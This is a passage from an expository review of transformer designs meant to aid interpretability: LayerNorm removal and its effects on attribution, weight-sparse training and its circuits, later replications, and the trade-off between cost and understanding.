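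Suppose the residual stream is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of lengths 5 and 12, so its length is 13, and a token's score depends only on the first vector. If the model divides the stream by its length, the score is 5/13, or about 0.38. Attribution that holds the divisor fixed assigns the second vector no effect on the score. But without that vector the score would be 5/5, or 1, so the vector lowered the score by about 0.62.

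Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a constant, its average over a few texts. Doing this in all layers at once ruined the model permanently, so Heimersheim changed one layer at a time and trained the model briefly after each change, starting with the feed-forward blocks, then the queries and keys, then the more sensitive values. The first token needed its own constant for most of the process because its vector is much longer than the others. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. It gives researchers a different architecture to study, although it is not strictly a redesign because it alters an existing model.

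Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They had to add a training penalty that keeps the vectors at different positions similar in size. The table compares the loss without normalization to the loss of the best version with normalization, which is either the original or one given the same amount of extra training.

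| Model | OpenWebText, with | Without | Filtered Pile, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

The differences are small, but longer training did not eliminate them. Heimersheim estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 is like having 93 million parameters instead of 117 million, and does not expect developers to accept that in a commercial model. Unfamiliar text can also cause far worse failures. On the unfiltered Pile, which includes tokens missing from OpenWebText, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Very few texts caused this high average, and the median loss was almost normal.

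Removing normalization from GPT-2 Small made direct logit attribution exact, as it mathematically had to. In the original model, the method's estimates for attention heads missed the true effect by an average of 49 percent of that effect's size. This error matters because researchers routinely hold the normalization divisor fixed. Heimersheim had taken the small increase in loss after removal as evidence that this practice probably hides nothing important. The later measurement makes that inference doubtful, because a model that can learn to work without normalization may still depend on it heavily before that training.

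Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value with one from another text. On sentences from the indirect-object task, Baroni and colleagues found the method no more accurate in models without normalization. Other nonlinear steps must therefore cause its errors, which many people had blamed on normalization.

In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the version without normalization it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads with an attention sink fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent, which is further evidence that sinks do not require huge vectors.

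Removing normalization left three neurons in the last feed-forward layer with no effect. In the original model, these neurons regulate confidence, apparently by changing the size of the residual stream and thus the number that normalization divides by. The altered model was overconfident, and the entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Removing normalization had therefore also removed part of the model's computation, so an explanation of how the altered model handles uncertainty would probably be wrong for the original.

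### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe OpenAI's attempt to discourage superposition more directly. If a neuron can have only a few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons becomes harder. After each optimizer update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The permitted share of nonzero weights fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero at each point.

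The team trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. The search could switch off any neuron, attention channel, or coordinate that a block reads or writes, by fixing it at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights connecting the remaining parts. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Switching off only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

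The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward block is positive for any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it attends from the last token to the opening quote and copies the quote's type.

Another circuit determines whether a nested Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth. A second head compares this depth with its sink logit. At low depth, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. At high depth, the head signals that two brackets are needed. Gao and colleagues report that sink logits generally made attention circuits cleaner and hardly affected the loss.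 Of the developers in these cases, only they chose the sink logit partly for interpretability.

Because the bracket circuit averages over the text, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model miss the second bracket. This prediction was correct, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

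The team chose the three circuits it studied closely because they seemed simple, though, and each took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the description have another 1,217. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A run that costs $1 million with a dense model would cost $100 million or more with a sparse one. Much of the difference comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers. A sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to fit those blocks, so they run on the chip's other circuits, which perform only about 60 trillion.

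### Later tests of sparse models

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match what the model computes. A pruned circuit can solve a task more simply than the full model does. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. Fixing a component at its average is a lenient test, and their circuits did much worse in early trials of a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other texts. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is therefore better established than the claim that these circuits are the model's actual mechanisms.

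Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when each weight matters, without choosing tasks. They set a weight in a feed-forward block to zero and had a language model write a short rule describing where predictions changed. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, if removing the weight raised the loss by 0.0004, for example, restoring it at those places had to undo at least 0.0003 of the increase, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 0.0001. One weight passed with the rule that the current word is "import" or "from".

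In a model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights reliably passed on text the language model had not seen, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M. Those two models differ in many ways. Drori's pair is a fairer comparison because both models have the same architecture, and 9.6 percent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the dense one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The test also favors sparse models to some extent, since a dense model might fail despite having clear structure in combinations of weights. Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable short rule.

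In 2026 researchers mainly used sparse models as objects of study. The subtitle of *Sparse Transformer* (2026) calls them a controlled testbed, and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains them because their circuits are small enough to compare. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it was still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

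### Cost, benefit and what stayed hidden

| Design | Cost | What improved | What stayed hidden or was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with extra normalization | Almost none | More neurons with a clear strongest response | Features in small activations that normalization restores |
| No normalization | Loss higher by 0.01 to 0.10 on familiar text | Attribution of outputs to components became exact | The model's control of its confidence |
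| Weight-sparse training | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Circuits about 16 times smaller | Possibly the full model's real mechanism, and concepts still spread over several neurons |

The three designs improved different things. Removing normalization made a standard tool valid and eliminated a step that analysts usually leave out of their analysis. Sparse training reduced the number of components per computation. SoLU made individual neurons easier to label but probably increased computation in a part of the model that nobody examines. Registers and output gates can have the same effect. Only the design that allowed superposition to continue had almost no penalty.

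The developers of the large released models discussed earlier do not report using any of these three changes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had anticipated that companies would be reluctant to spend millions of dollars more on a model that performs no better. Output gates and sink logits did not face this objection because developers could justify them by performance alone.

### Whether such designs can compete

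Results from three kinds of architecture give reason for optimism. SoLU shows that two architectures can perform equally well at 50 billion parameters and still differ in how easily people can label their neurons. For models without normalization, the loss penalty did not grow between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. For sparse models, Gao and colleagues found that enlarging the matrices while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. Larger matrices can therefore ease the trade-off between performance and interpretability, although making a given model sparser still worsens its predictions. Gao and colleagues also see room for faster software and for sparse versions of mixture-of-experts models.

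Sparse models might also be useful even if they can't compete with dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside a dense model, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the "quote type" value in a sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse models as capable as GPT-3, or training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow, important behavior such as deception.

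The post *interpretability isn't free* takes the pessimistic view, based on SoLU, that superposition is useful to a network, so preventing it will always hurt performance. SoLU's benefit also shrank in its largest model. For sparse training, Gao and colleagues argue that even specialized chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because routing each weight separately takes up space on the chip. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the training cost "terrible" and says the team accepts the downside of having to pretrain a special model in order to get clean circuits.

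The pessimists have the better evidence on weight-sparse training, since the method's inventors agree with them about the most capable models. It is less clear that every interpretable design must sacrifice performance. SoLU's initial loss of performance is consistent with the idea that superposition is valuable, but the added normalization may also have helped for other reasons, such as easier optimization. Nobody has shown how much performance a model must lose for a given gain in understanding, partly because the measures of understanding are in doubt.

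Redesigning architectures may also be less necessary than the researchers behind these projects assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description of computations as sparse autoencoder features do, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. Each neuron may still have more than one meaning, but this sparsity would let researchers look for compact circuits in models that developers already use.
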